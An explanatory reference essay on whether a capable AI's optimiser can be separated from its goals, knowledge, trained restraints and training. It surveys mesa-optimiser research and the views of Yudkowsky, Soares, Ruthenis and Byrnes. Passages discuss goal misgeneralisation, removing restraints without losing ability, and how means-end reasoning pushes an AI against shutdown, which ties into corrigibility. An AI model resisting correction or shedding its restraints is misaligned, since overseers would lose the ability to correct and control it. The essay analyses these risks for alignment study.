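# Whether general intelligence can be isolated as a compact optimiser, separate from its training constraints

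## What would it mean for an AI system's optimiser to be separable?

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, disagree about whether a highly capable system's optimiser can be separated from the rest of the system. Some think any AI able to handle a wide range of problems contains a simple, reusable part that does its optimising, here called the *core optimiser*. They think the system's goals, its knowledge and the restraints that developers trained into it are attached to this core and could be separated from it. Others think the system's ability is spread through knowledge, learned rules and values that nobody could separate.

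If an AI system's goal is a detachable component, developers might be able to replace a bad goal while keeping the system's capabilities. Someone might also be able to remove its restraints without reducing its abilities. If these parts are entangled, either change would probably damage the system, and it might be unclear what would count as making the change.

### Optimisers, heuristics and training

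An *optimiser* is a process that chooses among options by how well their expected results score against an objective. Satellite navigation software, for example, compares routes by predicted travel time and selects the quickest. It does this by *search*, which means generating possible actions or plans, evaluating them and picking one. A taxi driver who always takes the ring road after four o'clock is instead following a *heuristic*, a learned rule that gives good actions in familiar cases without comparing outcomes. The driver may arrive just as soon on most days, but when the ring road is closed the rule fails, while the software can search for another route if it knows about the closure.

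Search requires predictions. The part of a system that predicts what will happen, including the results of its own actions, is its *world model*; for the navigation software, this is the road map and the traffic estimates. A *policy* is the full mapping from what a system observes to what it does, however it computes that mapping, so the driver and the software both have one. *Policy function approximations (PFAs)*, a web guide to decision methods, puts policies that map a situation directly to a decision, without solving an optimisation problem, in a separate class. It includes both lookup tables and neural networks in this class. Lookup tables clearly belong there, but neural networks are harder to classify because a large enough network could carry out a search while computing its output.

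A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. To set them, developers choose a score, such as the error in predicting the next word or the reward for winning a game, and run an algorithm called *gradient descent*. The algorithm works out which small change to each parameter would improve the score, makes those changes, and repeats this many times. Gradient descent is therefore an optimiser whose options are the possible settings of the parameters. The network it produces may or may not be an optimiser too.

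Developers usually train language models in two stages. The first produces a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text. The second, *post-training*, shapes the model's behaviour using, for example, sample conversations, answers that people have rated, or problems with checkable solutions. Post-training can also add ability. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific assessment, developers increasingly look to it for such gains. *Training constraints* means what training imposes besides ability: the objective it rewards, the data it supplies, and the restraints and character that developers add later.

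### The learned optimiser

The debate usually starts from a definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function it represents explicitly. A network that becomes an optimiser through training is a *learned optimiser*, or *mesa-optimiser*, a term the paper coined.

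Whether a system meets the definition depends on the algorithm inside it, so we cannot tell from its behaviour alone. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer did any optimising. Likewise, an image classifier can make few errors without comparing options, because gradient descent tuned it well.

A learned optimiser has an objective that its own search uses, in addition to the score used in training. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger said that once a model selects among many possibilities by some criterion, the criterion has become "an objective of sorts". Gradient descent selects networks by their outputs, so any internal objective that produces good outputs during training can survive. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In new mazes with blue doors and red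 objects that are not doors, it may go to the doors, or it may navigate with equal skill to the red objects. In the second case, its ability has carried over to the new mazes but the intended goal has not.

Why would training produce such a thing? One argument is that search copes better with variety. Hubinger and colleagues sketch it with a toy model. Suppose an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which calls for a completely different policy. Training has a fixed budget $P$ of optimisation, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates still under consideration. To produce a network that can do $x$ bits of optimising for itself whenever it acts costs $f(x)$ of that budget. The remainder goes into tuning ready-made responses, and training has to spread it over all $N$ situations. The network, by contrast, can spend its own $x$ bits entirely on the situation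 in front of it. The optimisation that each situation receives is then

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

If $f$ is smooth and rises ever more steeply, and the budget is large enough, differentiating shows that extra search ability is worthwhile as long as training uses fewer than $N$ bits to add one more bit of it. If training uses 50 bits, the addition is worthwhile in an environment with 1,000 kinds of situation but not in one with 10. More diverse environments therefore favour a learned optimiser more strongly.

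The model was presented as a toy with questionable simplifications, two of which matter here. It treats the $N$ situations as separate, but real situations overlap, so a heuristic tuned for one often helps with another, and training effort is diluted by less than the full factor of $N$. It also assumes that the training effort $f(x)$ needed to produce an optimiser does not depend on $N$, on the grounds that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks much the same in every environment. That is close to assuming that a core optimiser exists, which is the point in dispute. If good search in chemistry and good search in diplomacy need different machinery, $f(x)$ would rise with $N$ and the conclusion would be weaker.

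Compression is another reason training might produce an optimiser. Training tends to favour simple networks over complicated ones that perform equally well, and a procedure for finding good actions can take much less space to write down than a list of those actions. Learning to predict human behaviour might also produce one, because the system must reason about agents who optimise and may be able to reuse that machinery to make its own choices.

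The 2019 paper also describes features of training that make a learned optimiser less likely. Tic-tac-toe needs no search, since a few simple rules give perfect play. Gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, and a partial search algorithm may not improve performance, so training might never reach a complete one. Pressure to answer quickly favours heuristics worked out beforehand. Hubinger and colleagues thought that, for many systems of the time, training was more likely to produce a network of highly tuned heuristics. They had no example of a learned optimiser that had arisen without being designed. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports finding one in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

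### A maze of 100 cells

We can check the compression argument on a small case, a maze on a ten-by-ten grid with one cell as the goal. One way to solve it is with a table that gives a move (up, down, left or right) for each of the other 99 cells. A table that covers every possible goal needs 99 entries for each of 100 goals, or 9,900 in total.

The alternative is a short search program that takes the goal as an input. It lists the cells one step away, then those two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal, and then makes the first move of the route it found. The same dozen lines of code work for all 100 goals. But the program needs a map, and it has to visit up to 100 cells for each decision, while the table requires a single lookup.

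Whether the table or the search program is more compact depends on the number of goals. A choice among four directions takes 2 bits, so the table takes 198 bits for one goal and 19,800 for all 100. The search program also needs a map, which takes 180 bits, one for each border between neighbouring cells to record whether it is open or walled. If the code takes roughly 2,400 bits (about 300 characters), the map and code together take about 2,600. The table is therefore much smaller for a single goal, about the same size for thirteen goals, and more than seven times as large for all 100. In a similar example, Hubinger and colleagues supply the maze as an input, so the program doesn't have to store a map. They suggest that, in this setup, training on just one long, complicated maze might produce a program that can solve all mazes.

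Suppose training always places the goal in the bottom right corner. The 99-entry table and the search program make the same moves from every starting cell (provided they break ties between equally short routes the same way), and they earn the same score. If the goal then moves to the top left, the table still leads to the bottom right, while the search program, given the new goal, goes to the top left.

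Two variants complicate the test. If a programmer writes the bottom right corner into the search program as a constant, the program still heads for that corner when the goal moves, just as the single-goal table does. But if somebody walls off a corridor and marks the wall on the map, the program finds a way round, while the table directs its user into the wall. The 9,900-entry table can direct its user to a goal in any cell without searching, but it fails when the walls change. So whether a system can follow a new goal is not enough to tell whether it searches.

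### Separate from what, and in what sense?

Calling an optimiser separable can mean any of four things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

Alignment researchers most often discuss separation from the *goal*. In the search program that takes its goal as an input, the goal occupies one variable, and changing this variable redirects everything else. *Retargeting* is the general name for changing what a learned optimiser aims at while leaving its ability intact. In *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a system might be built. In *clean* goal-directedness, a system's cognition divides neatly into a *goal slot*, a replaceable representation of what the system aims at, and an engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. In *messy* goal-directedness, the pursuit of goals emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, in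 which goals, beliefs and abilities are hard to separate.

An optimiser might also be separate from its *knowledge*. The maze program works with any map, so its separation is complete. Separation is less impressive on harder problems. Hubinger and colleagues note that the best programs for Go, chess and shogi at the time combined a hand-written tree search with learned heuristics. Without those heuristics, the search would still run, but it would play badly because these games have so many possible continuations. One could therefore isolate a compact optimiser in this sense and lose most of the program's skill.

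A *restraint* is a trained disposition not to do certain things, or to stay within an authorised scope. Suppose the maze-solver must never enter cell 37. A programmer could add a check that blocks the move, draw a wall around the cell on the map, or give any route through it a terrible score. All three designs can produce identical behaviour, but the restraint is in a filter in the first, the world model in the second and the objective in the third, so removing it means editing a different component each time. In the table, the restraint has no location of its own because it affects every entry whose shortest route would have passed through cell 37. Developers of real systems also place safeguards outside the network. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), from a project that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes how they combine safeguards in training with others at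 deployment and in monitoring after release. An outside filter is separable by construction, so the dispute is over restraints stored in the parameters.

Lastly, an optimiser might be separate from the *training that formed it*. A programmer can write the maze search without any training, and the same code could in principle emerge from training on quite different mazes. The table's entries, by contrast, apply only to the maze and goal that produced them. If general intelligence has a simple core, very different training histories should produce much the same core.

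Each of these claims also comes in three strengths. The weakest is that one can *describe* the system as an optimiser plus the rest. This is easy to satisfy, since "it takes the shortest route to the corner" describes the 99-entry table perfectly, though nothing in the table compares routes. A stronger claim is that a *distinct part* of the system does the optimising. The strongest is that this part is *portable*, meaning it still works when somebody moves or redirects it. A distinct part need not be portable. If a programmer wrote the bottom right corner into the search routine in forty places, with shortcuts that work only for that corner, the routine would still be a recognisable part of the program, but a new goal would break it.

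The grid below, which is original to this reference, combines the separations with the strengths. The researchers whose work it helps to sort do not use it.

| The optimiser is separate from | One can describe it so | A distinct part does the optimising | The part is portable |
|---|---|---|---|
| its goal | The behaviour fits the pursuit of some goal | One component represents the goal and others use it | A new goal in the same place brings equally skilled pursuit of that goal |
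| its knowledge | The behaviour fits a set of facts plus a method for using them | Different components store facts and compare plans | The comparing part works with a new store of facts |
| its trained restraints | The system appears able to do more than it does | Identifiable components hold actions back | Ability stays whole after their removal |
| the training that formed it | One description fits systems with different training | The same part appears in all of them | The part works in domains far from its training |

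The 2019 definition of a learned optimiser falls between the first two columns. It requires more than a description, because the search must actually take place and the objective must be explicit. But Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimiser" for the whole network that implements the search, and warn against taking it to mean a subsystem or an agent inside the network. A network could therefore meet their definition while its search runs through all its parameters, mixed with everything else it has learned. They also leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent objectives. The claim that general intelligence has a compact core that would survive a change of goal, knowledge, restraints and training belongs in the right-hand column of every row.

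## Why do some researchers think general intelligence has a simple core?

The case for a portable core optimiser starts from the fact that humans design rockets and prove theorems, although natural selection never rewarded our ancestors for doing either. Whatever lets us do these things must be useful for more than the tasks that shaped it. Several alignment researchers have concluded that it is also simple. Four of them explain the idea at some length, but they mean different things by it.

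### Four versions of the claim

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 22 he claims that "a relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated cognitive machines work. Without it, he says, there would be only unrelated special-purpose solutions and no general intelligence. He argues that training would find this core because questions about what the environment is like, or which actions would change it in a given way, have something like a single right answer. A system with false beliefs makes wrong predictions and scores worse in training, so gradient descent corrects the beliefs. Nothing comparable corrects its goals, because many different goals are consistent and fit the training cases equally well.

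Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, made a related argument the same year. He argued that many different training tasks teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that a simple logical structure underlies those lessons. He compares this structure to the laws of arithmetic, which explain countless facts about pooling and sharing out things like apples. He also compares good reasoning to a well with sloping sides. Once training has pushed a system far enough, it slides towards the bottom wherever it started. In his view, this process determines how the system thinks, but not what goal it has.

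Thane Ruthenis goes further in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). He thinks a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and he offers two precedents. The first is Turing completeness, which suggests to him that an important ability can be all-or-nothing. A *Turing-complete* system can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory, but a system that narrowly misses the requirement cannot. The second is probability theory, which he regards as the one correct way to reason from partial information, since a few modest requirements of consistency are enough to fix its rules. This suggests to him that the world may allow only one way of doing something well.

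Ruthenis argues that humans have the general ability because we can model any mathematical object, with pen and paper if necessary. He says we can also turn a mass of detail into a new concept, such as when we treat a crowd of traders as a market, and then use that concept to make plans. He adds that every step of general reasoning needs an objective as input, and that any objective will do. This describes a core optimiser with a goal slot, in the strongest sense distinguished in the previous section.

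In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, predicts that researchers will discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack. His main evidence is the human brain, whose cortex he thinks runs a largely uniform learning algorithm. People can learn industrial design, or work out how to steer an unfamiliar robot, with the brain they already have. Byrnes expects a single AI design to be able to do the same.

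These researchers mean different kinds of thing by a "core". Yudkowsky's core is an explanation of why minds work, and it need not correspond to a part of them, just as the laws of thermodynamics explain every steam engine without being a component of one. Soares describes where training leads. Ruthenis means a part that forms inside a trained system and can be present or absent, while Byrnes means a way of learning that exists before the system has learned anything. They also disagree about which systems could have a core. Byrnes and Ruthenis think that language models lack it, whereas Soares's argument doesn't exclude them.

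### The shared argument

None of the four lays the reasoning out as a list of premises, but it has roughly this shape:

1. The world has regularities that recur across subjects, so some ways of predicting and planning are useful almost everywhere.
2. Training on varied tasks therefore rewards the same ways of thinking again and again.
3. Those ways of thinking have a short description.
4. A system learns them by acquiring one mechanism, which it then uses for every task.
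5. That mechanism accounts for most of what the system can do.

If all five premises are true, a capable system contains a core optimiser, and since that optimiser can serve any goal, the goal is an input to it. Byrnes would reject the second premise for language models, because he thinks imitating human text teaches them something else. He reaches the same conclusion by arguing from how the brain works.

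Few people dispute that some methods, such as splitting a problem into parts and checking the result, are useful almost everywhere, from cookery to physics. But training on varied tasks won't necessarily instil them, because a system may be able to earn the same reward with heuristics. Soares's evidence is natural selection, which produced general intelligence without foresight. This shows that it can happen, but we can't tell from one case how often training would produce the same result.

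A commenter on Soares's post also asked whether thinking accurately and pursuing goals coherently are one set of lessons or two. A system might learn to think accurately, as scientists must, well before it learns to pursue goals coherently, for instance by avoiding shutdown. The commenter compared this to matter and energy, which are the same thing at a deep level, although a society that can harness enormous amounts of energy still cannot produce matter in bulk. A system that had learned only to predict well would have a world model but no core optimiser, because a core optimiser requires having learned to pursue goals.

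The premise that good thinking has a short description is true of ideal reasoning. The rule for updating a probability on new evidence fits on one line. But applying it exactly requires considering every way the facts might combine, and just fifty yes-or-no facts can combine in about a quadrillion ways. Any real reasoner therefore takes shortcuts, and shortcuts that work well in chess may be useless in chemistry. The short description might leave out most of what makes a practical reasoner work.

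### Do shared lessons imply a shared mechanism?

Suppose 1% of the patients at a clinic have a certain disease. A test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy people. Out of 10,000 patients, 90 of the 100 with the disease test positive, and so do 891 of the 9,900 without it. So a patient with a positive result has about a 9% chance of having the disease.

One doctor works this out from the three percentages. A second doctor can't do the calculation but remembers from years at the clinic that about one in eleven patients with positive results turned out to be ill. Both doctors reach the same estimate, and both obey probability theory. Then they move to a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease. The first doctor recalculates and gets 53%, while the second keeps expecting one in eleven until enough new cases have come in.

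A law that all good reasoners obey constrains their answers, and different mechanisms can satisfy it. Long addition on paper, an abacus and a printed table of sums all obey the laws of arithmetic, but they have no working parts in common. This weakens the arguments for a simple core that draw on arithmetic and probability theory.

Defenders of a simple core can argue from compression, since a doctor who moved between a thousand clinics would find one rule easier to learn than a thousand numbers. But a reasoner could compress its experience a great deal and still have no single core, if it learned one rule for clinics, another for insurance and a third for weather, each general within its own field.

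Yudkowsky gives another example of how widely a mechanism can apply. He writes that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because every algorithm for driving red cars also works on blue ones. Ruthenis applies this to dangerous abilities and argues that nobody could remove an AI's ability to deceive while leaving its skill at engineering nanotechnology. The car example holds because colour makes no difference to driving. Ruthenis's argument assumes that engineering and deception are as closely related as driving red and blue cars, but the car example is no evidence that they are.

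### Why 222 + 222 = 555?

Yudkowsky argues that *corrigibility*, a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off, would be hard to combine with a simple core of general intelligence. He suggests that training a generally intelligent system to be corrigible is like taking a machine that has learned arithmetic from many problems and getting it to answer, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555.

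If 222 + 222 were 555, doubling a whole number could give an odd one, and subtracting 222 from both sides would make 222 equal to 333. A machine trained to reason from the false sum will spread the error through the rest of its arithmetic. A machine trained only to recite it will still answer 444 when asked for 221 + 223, which contradicts the recited sum. Yudkowsky expects this kind of training to work on familiar problems but fail on unfamiliar ones.

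But 222 + 222 has a correct answer, and it is less clear that the question of whether to accept being switched off has one. Yudkowsky himself thinks intelligence can serve almost any goal. The maze search in the previous section, which avoids cell 37 because routes through it score badly, is not making a mistake.

Yudkowsky replies that general reasoning about means and ends will tend to count against shutdown, because being switched off would stop a machine from fetching the coffee or achieving nearly any other goal. He also reports that MIRI looked for a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown itself, and failed to find one. This gives the analogy some support for corrigibility, but much less for a restraint such as keeping out of cell 37, which interferes little with most goals.

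The analogy also assumes that there is a single mechanism. One false sum contradicts so much because everything in arithmetic depends on everything else. In a network made up of many local rules, an odd rule about shutdown might contradict very little.

### What would crossing a threshold show?

Even if a single mechanism exists, it might explain only a small part of what a capable system can do. Ruthenis's comparison with Turing completeness illustrates this, though he didn't intend it to.

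In the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a critic pointed out that the threshold for Turing completeness is extremely low, giving Rule 110 as one example. Rule 110 governs a row of cells, each on or off, in which every cell changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Those three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits specify the entire rule. Given a long enough row and enough time, Rule 110 can run any program, including a chess engine. But someone has to supply the engine, which contains all the skill at chess. The critic suspected that cognition also has a minimal general-purpose mechanism that is easy to come by, and that competence depends on what accumulates on top of it.

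Ruthenis answered that Turing completeness is only a prerequisite for general intelligence, which he understands as a method of planning that can use any new concept as soon as it appears in the world model. Animals, he thinks, have to learn what to do with a new concept through experience. His example is a person who has forgotten tic-tac-toe and is given the rules, an hour to think, and then some games against a machine that moves at random. He says the person would win easily, partly from having practised in their head but also because they could see from the rules alone that the centre square is a good one to take.

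The critic was unconvinced, because engineers have combined general-purpose computers with planning algorithms for decades and most of the gains have come from other changes. The critic also argued that language and culture might explain the gap between humans and other animals without any extra mechanism, since they let people build on what others have found out. Ruthenis replied that language and culture would be impossible without the mechanism. By the end, he thought the discussion might not get further without mathematical frameworks and experiments.

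The critic has the stronger argument about competence. Turing completeness is all-or-nothing, but a planning method that depends on it might handle only some new concepts, or handle them slowly and badly. Ruthenis also concedes that a newly formed general component could have little computing power and that heuristics might override it most of the time. A system just over the threshold would then behave much like one just below it. On that account, a system's skill comes largely from its resources, knowledge and practice, even if the core makes further growth possible.

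### A simple learning algorithm or a simple learned system?

"Simple core" may refer to the learning procedure or to what it produces. In the maze, for example, a short program could fill in the 9,900-entry table by trial and error, keeping the moves that lead to the goal soonest. The program would work for any maze of that size, but the table it produced would fail when somebody moved a wall.

People sometimes infer that a learned system is simple because the algorithm that trains it is simple. A commenter on Byrnes's *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) suggested that a model's goals and reasoning abilities should contain very little information, because a script for reinforcement learning (RL, or training by reward) takes only 500 lines of code. Five hundred lines come to perhaps 20 kilobytes, while a network with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each,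 takes up 200 gigabytes, ten million times as much. Nobody could rebuild the network from the script without the training data and the random numbers that training started from. The length of the script is therefore not evidence that reasoning occupies only a small part of a network, though the commenter may be right about that.

The four versions differ on whether the core is a learning algorithm or something that training produces. Byrnes's core is a learning algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* he describes general intelligence as the ability to figure out things one does not yet know, and he expects a finished system to know a great deal. Ruthenis's component forms inside a network as gradient descent trains it, and Yudkowsky and Soares also describe something that training produces. Byrnes could therefore be right about the algorithm even if goals, knowledge and habits are inseparable in every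 system it trains.

A simple learning algorithm is not much help to someone who wants to replace a goal or remove a restraint, because they have to edit the learned system. The algorithm matters more if the system keeps learning after its release. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to do this, and he warns that tests of its abilities would soon be out of date, because it could later figure out things it did not understand when tested. For the same reason, it might relearn an ability that its developers had removed.

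### How much effort would a simple core save?

Byrnes concludes from the simplicity of his core that human-level AI would need little computation. He guesses that one consumer gaming graphics card could run such a system at human speed, and even train it from scratch. He thinks training would take a thousandth of the computation that language models required in 2022. His reference point is GPT-4, which took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, so the new system would need about $2 \times 10^{22}$. He bases the guess on his views about what the brain computes and does not defend it in the post.

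Byrnes also expects the research effort to be small. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he expects it to take 0 to 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. He reads *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast, as allowing millions of person-years for the same step. He thinks the step would take no more than two calendar years, and that superintelligence will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.

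Nobody has found such a core, but Byrnes argues that simple ideas can be hard to discover. He cites the elegant framework for reasoning about cause and effect that Judea Pearl and others worked out after decades of confusion. Yudkowsky's list includes an example from AI. Most neural networks used a complicated function called a sigmoid to process signals between layers, and it took researchers decades to discover and adopt a much better function that just turns negative numbers into zero.

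Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, challenged the estimates in a long comment under Byrnes's post. He observed that much of a modern language model also has a simple core, which a 30-page guide could convey, yet getting from that core to today's systems took many years of research. He expects any successor to develop in the same way. Researchers would first build a weak, inefficient version, run it on very large clusters of computers and perhaps combine it with language models. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

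Greenblatt also disputes a comparison with AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Byrnes holds that the hard part is reaching the level of a skilled human, and that little further work then makes such a program far better than any human. Greenblatt estimates that this second step takes 30 to 300 times as much computation, and he expects lower returns in practice when AI systems are catching up with the best human experts.

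Byrnes answered in the discussion that people tend to exaggerate the brain's complexity. He also argued that an incomplete version of the new method would do nothing that language models could not already do. Years of work would come before anyone was impressed, and his estimate covers only what comes after that. He did not think adding imitation would produce useful early versions either. When Alice doesn't follow something Bob says, she asks him what he means. A module in her brain that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would get in the way of her understanding.

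In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes says it is somewhat misleading to claim that many small improvements have made language models far more efficient. To the extent that the claim is true, he attributes the improvements to language models' reliance on data and computing power, and he does not expect them to be a guide to brain-like AI.

Language models are the closest precedent for a broadly capable AI, and they support Greenblatt's view. Byrnes's answer about incomplete versions is consistent, but it makes his estimate depend on when he starts counting, which is when the new AI can do impressive things that language models cannot. As language models improve, that point moves later and less work remains after it, regardless of how simple the core is.

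### Do language models lack the core?

Ruthenis explained in 2023 how a language model might seem general without being so. If a user tells a model that the made-up word "vulpnftj" stands for −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, it outputs 2, though it has almost certainly never seen the word used as a variable. He proposes that the model has a ready-made procedure for arithmetic with a blank for the variable's name, and similar procedures at higher levels for algebra, mathematics and philosophy. With enough of these procedures it can respond sensibly to nearly anything, but it can't create new ones, because only gradient descent does that. He admitted that such a system would be very hard to tell from a weak general intelligence by its behaviour.

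Byrnes holds a similar view. In the 2026 discussion under *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, he repeated his claim that humans can figure things out, especially over long periods, in a way that language models cannot and never will. He acknowledged that this claim is tricky to turn into predictions about what future models will be unable to do. His example in 2025 was founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He compared existing AI to people who could manage only small parts of such a project and needed angels to keep it on course.

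Systems have improved a great deal since then. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from a few months before Byrnes's post. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, though METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

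People who expect language models to reach general intelligence can take this as a sign that no ingredient is missing. But an argument Byrnes made about training with checkable answers also bears on such figures. Suppose a problem requires 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time has a $0.1^{20}$ chance of solving it, which is effectively zero. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, the chance becomes $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The model now solves problems it never solved before, even though it could already get each step right some of the time.

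The same arithmetic applies to long tasks. If failures are independent, a model that fails at 1% of steps has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and one that fails at 0.1% has an even chance of completing about 693. So the horizon could grow tenfold from better reliability alone. But failures in real work aren't independent. Someone doing a 16-hour task has to notice mistakes and recover from them, and staying on course in this way is part of what Ruthenis means by general intelligence. Longer horizons are therefore some evidence of the ability in dispute, even if they don't show what produces it.

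Unfamiliar problems test the ability to figure things out more directly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive environments in which the player has to discover what to do. Humans can solve all of them, but when the test came out in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard supporting software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. Byrnes can't easily object that the software did part of the work, because he counts tools and supporting software as part of what he calls a language model. He could more reasonably object that small environments don't require anyone to build up understanding over months.

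Other evidence from the same month supports Byrnes's view. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed successfully, so the agents often still needed the outside help that Byrnes compares to angels.

The two sides also interpret recent mathematical results differently. Language models have produced new proofs, including one on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. In the discussion under Byrnes's post on imitative learning, a commenter argued that mathematical discoveries very often consist of a small new idea that rearranges familiar material. If so, the small size of the new ideas in these proofs doesn't suggest that the models lack anything. Byrnes answered that this is true only of small advances,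 whereas mathematicians as a community developed a whole body of ideas over 200 years. AlphaZero surpassed centuries of accumulated knowledge about chess and Go in 72 hours of training, and he sees nothing on that scale in language models. In his view, mathematicians who study the new proofs learn something small that fits into concepts they already have.

These results count against any version of Byrnes's claim on which a system without the core must fail at long or unfamiliar tasks. They do not refute the version about building up a new body of understanding over months or years, partly because it makes few predictions that anyone can check yet, so the lack of a refutation is only weak support for it. The results also don't show whether language models have the core. If they have become general without it, the core is less important than all four researchers suppose. If training has given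 it to them, Byrnes and Ruthenis were wrong about language models, but Soares was right about where training leads.

Byrnes's position is easiest to test on *continual learning*, the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skills after training. He argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that a system cannot learn this ability by imitation. A commenter objected that a system which gains new knowledge and skills by any means is still learning, and cited February 2026 work in which the company Sakana AI turned documents into instant updates to a language model. But Byrnes has in mind more than absorbing a document somebody else wrote. His standard is closer to a student who starts with a first course in number theory and, many years later, understands the most advanced work in the field.

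## Does the human brain show that such a core exists?

Humans are the only example of general intelligence that everyone in this debate accepts. Proponents of a simple core argue that because natural selection produced our brains fairly quickly and with little genetic material, at least one compact route to general intelligence must exist.

People can build rockets without having evolved to do so. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes adds that not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees, that the human genome is rather small, and that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has a similar structure throughout. This similarity fits his view that the cortex runs one learning algorithm.

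Bees can build hives and beavers can build dams, but neither can learn to build what the other does. People can design both without having an instinct for either. Proponents of a core infer that hives, dams and rockets share subproblems, which we tend to overlook because the tasks look so different. An ancient Greek would have seen little in common between steering a ship and forging a sword, yet both involve arranging small steps into longer sequences and correcting one's movements along the way. This is a fair point, but sequencing steps and correcting movements are already two abilities, and neuroscientists associate them with different parts of the brain.

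### How much can a genome specify?

DNA is a string of chemical letters of four kinds, so each letter carries 2 bits. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, which gives

$$3.1\times 10^{9}\times 2 = 6.2\times 10^{9}\ \text{bits} \approx 775\ \text{megabytes}.$$

We inherit two copies of the genome, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds little information. Together they contain slightly more information than a compact disc holds. This is an upper limit on the genetic information for building the brain, since much of our DNA has no known function and much of the rest concerns other organs.

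The part of the genome that distinguishes us from chimpanzees is smaller still. Estimates of how much DNA the two species share range from about 95% to nearly 99%, depending on whether they include inserted and deleted stretches. At the lowest estimate, about 39 of the genome's 775 megabytes differ. Both lineages have changed since they split, so perhaps 20 megabytes of changes arose on ours. But a short genetic change need not create a new mechanism. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and a few changes to the timing of growth might account for much of the difference in size.

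The 775 megabytes limit the instructions for growing a brain that can learn, including its initial wiring, learning rules, and drives such as hunger and fear, but they don't limit the adult mind. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections between neurons. Recording a single bit about each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the size of the genome, so most of that detail must come from experience or chance. The learner can be far more compact than what it learns, as with the short program that filled in the 9,900-entry maze table.

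Byrnes's count of about 100 million repeating units in the cortex supports the same conclusion. If the entire genome described only these units, one at a time, it would have 62 bits for each, or less than eight characters of text. The genome must therefore use a shared recipe for building them.

The human genome is too small to specify every adult skill, but it has plenty of room for specialised parts of the brain, so the argument from its size shows less than proponents sometimes want it to. If an innate circuit for one special purpose took 100 kilobytes to specify, the genome's 775 megabytes would have room for 7,750 such circuits, and the 20 megabytes that arose on our lineage would have room for 200.

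### Is the cortex one learning algorithm?

The best evidence for a uniform cortex is that the same tissue can evidently learn quite different things. In people who have been blind from an early age, areas that normally process vision respond to touch and sound instead. Blind people can also learn to recognise objects through devices that turn a camera's image into a pattern of touch on the skin.

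But the cortex isn't the same all over. One of its usual six layers is thick in the main visual area and hard to find in the main motor area. A widely used map divides each hemisphere into 180 regions. Byrnes can reply that one algorithm might run with different settings in different places, and the word "more-or-less" in his claim allows for that. He also says nobody knows how the cortex works, and dozens of theories about its layers contradict one another. Until somebody works out the algorithm, the case for its uniformity rests largely on similar anatomy, which is an uncertain guide because two identical computers can run different programs.

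For readers who doubt that the cortex is uniform, Byrnes argues instead from the whole brain, which the genome still has to specify. This argument is safer, but the whole brain includes the drives that determine what a learner pursues. A small genome therefore gives no reason to think that the learning algorithm can be separated from its drives.

If every patch of the cortex ran the same learning algorithm, the core optimiser would be everywhere in it, and no one region would do the optimising for the rest. Evidence for a distinct part would have to come from elsewhere, and people usually look for it in intelligence tests and brain injuries.

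### The general factor in test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Marks in French and English, for instance, had a correlation of 0.67, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. He proposed that each result depends partly on a *general factor*, $g$, and partly on something specific to the test:

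$$x_i=\lambda_i g+e_i.$$

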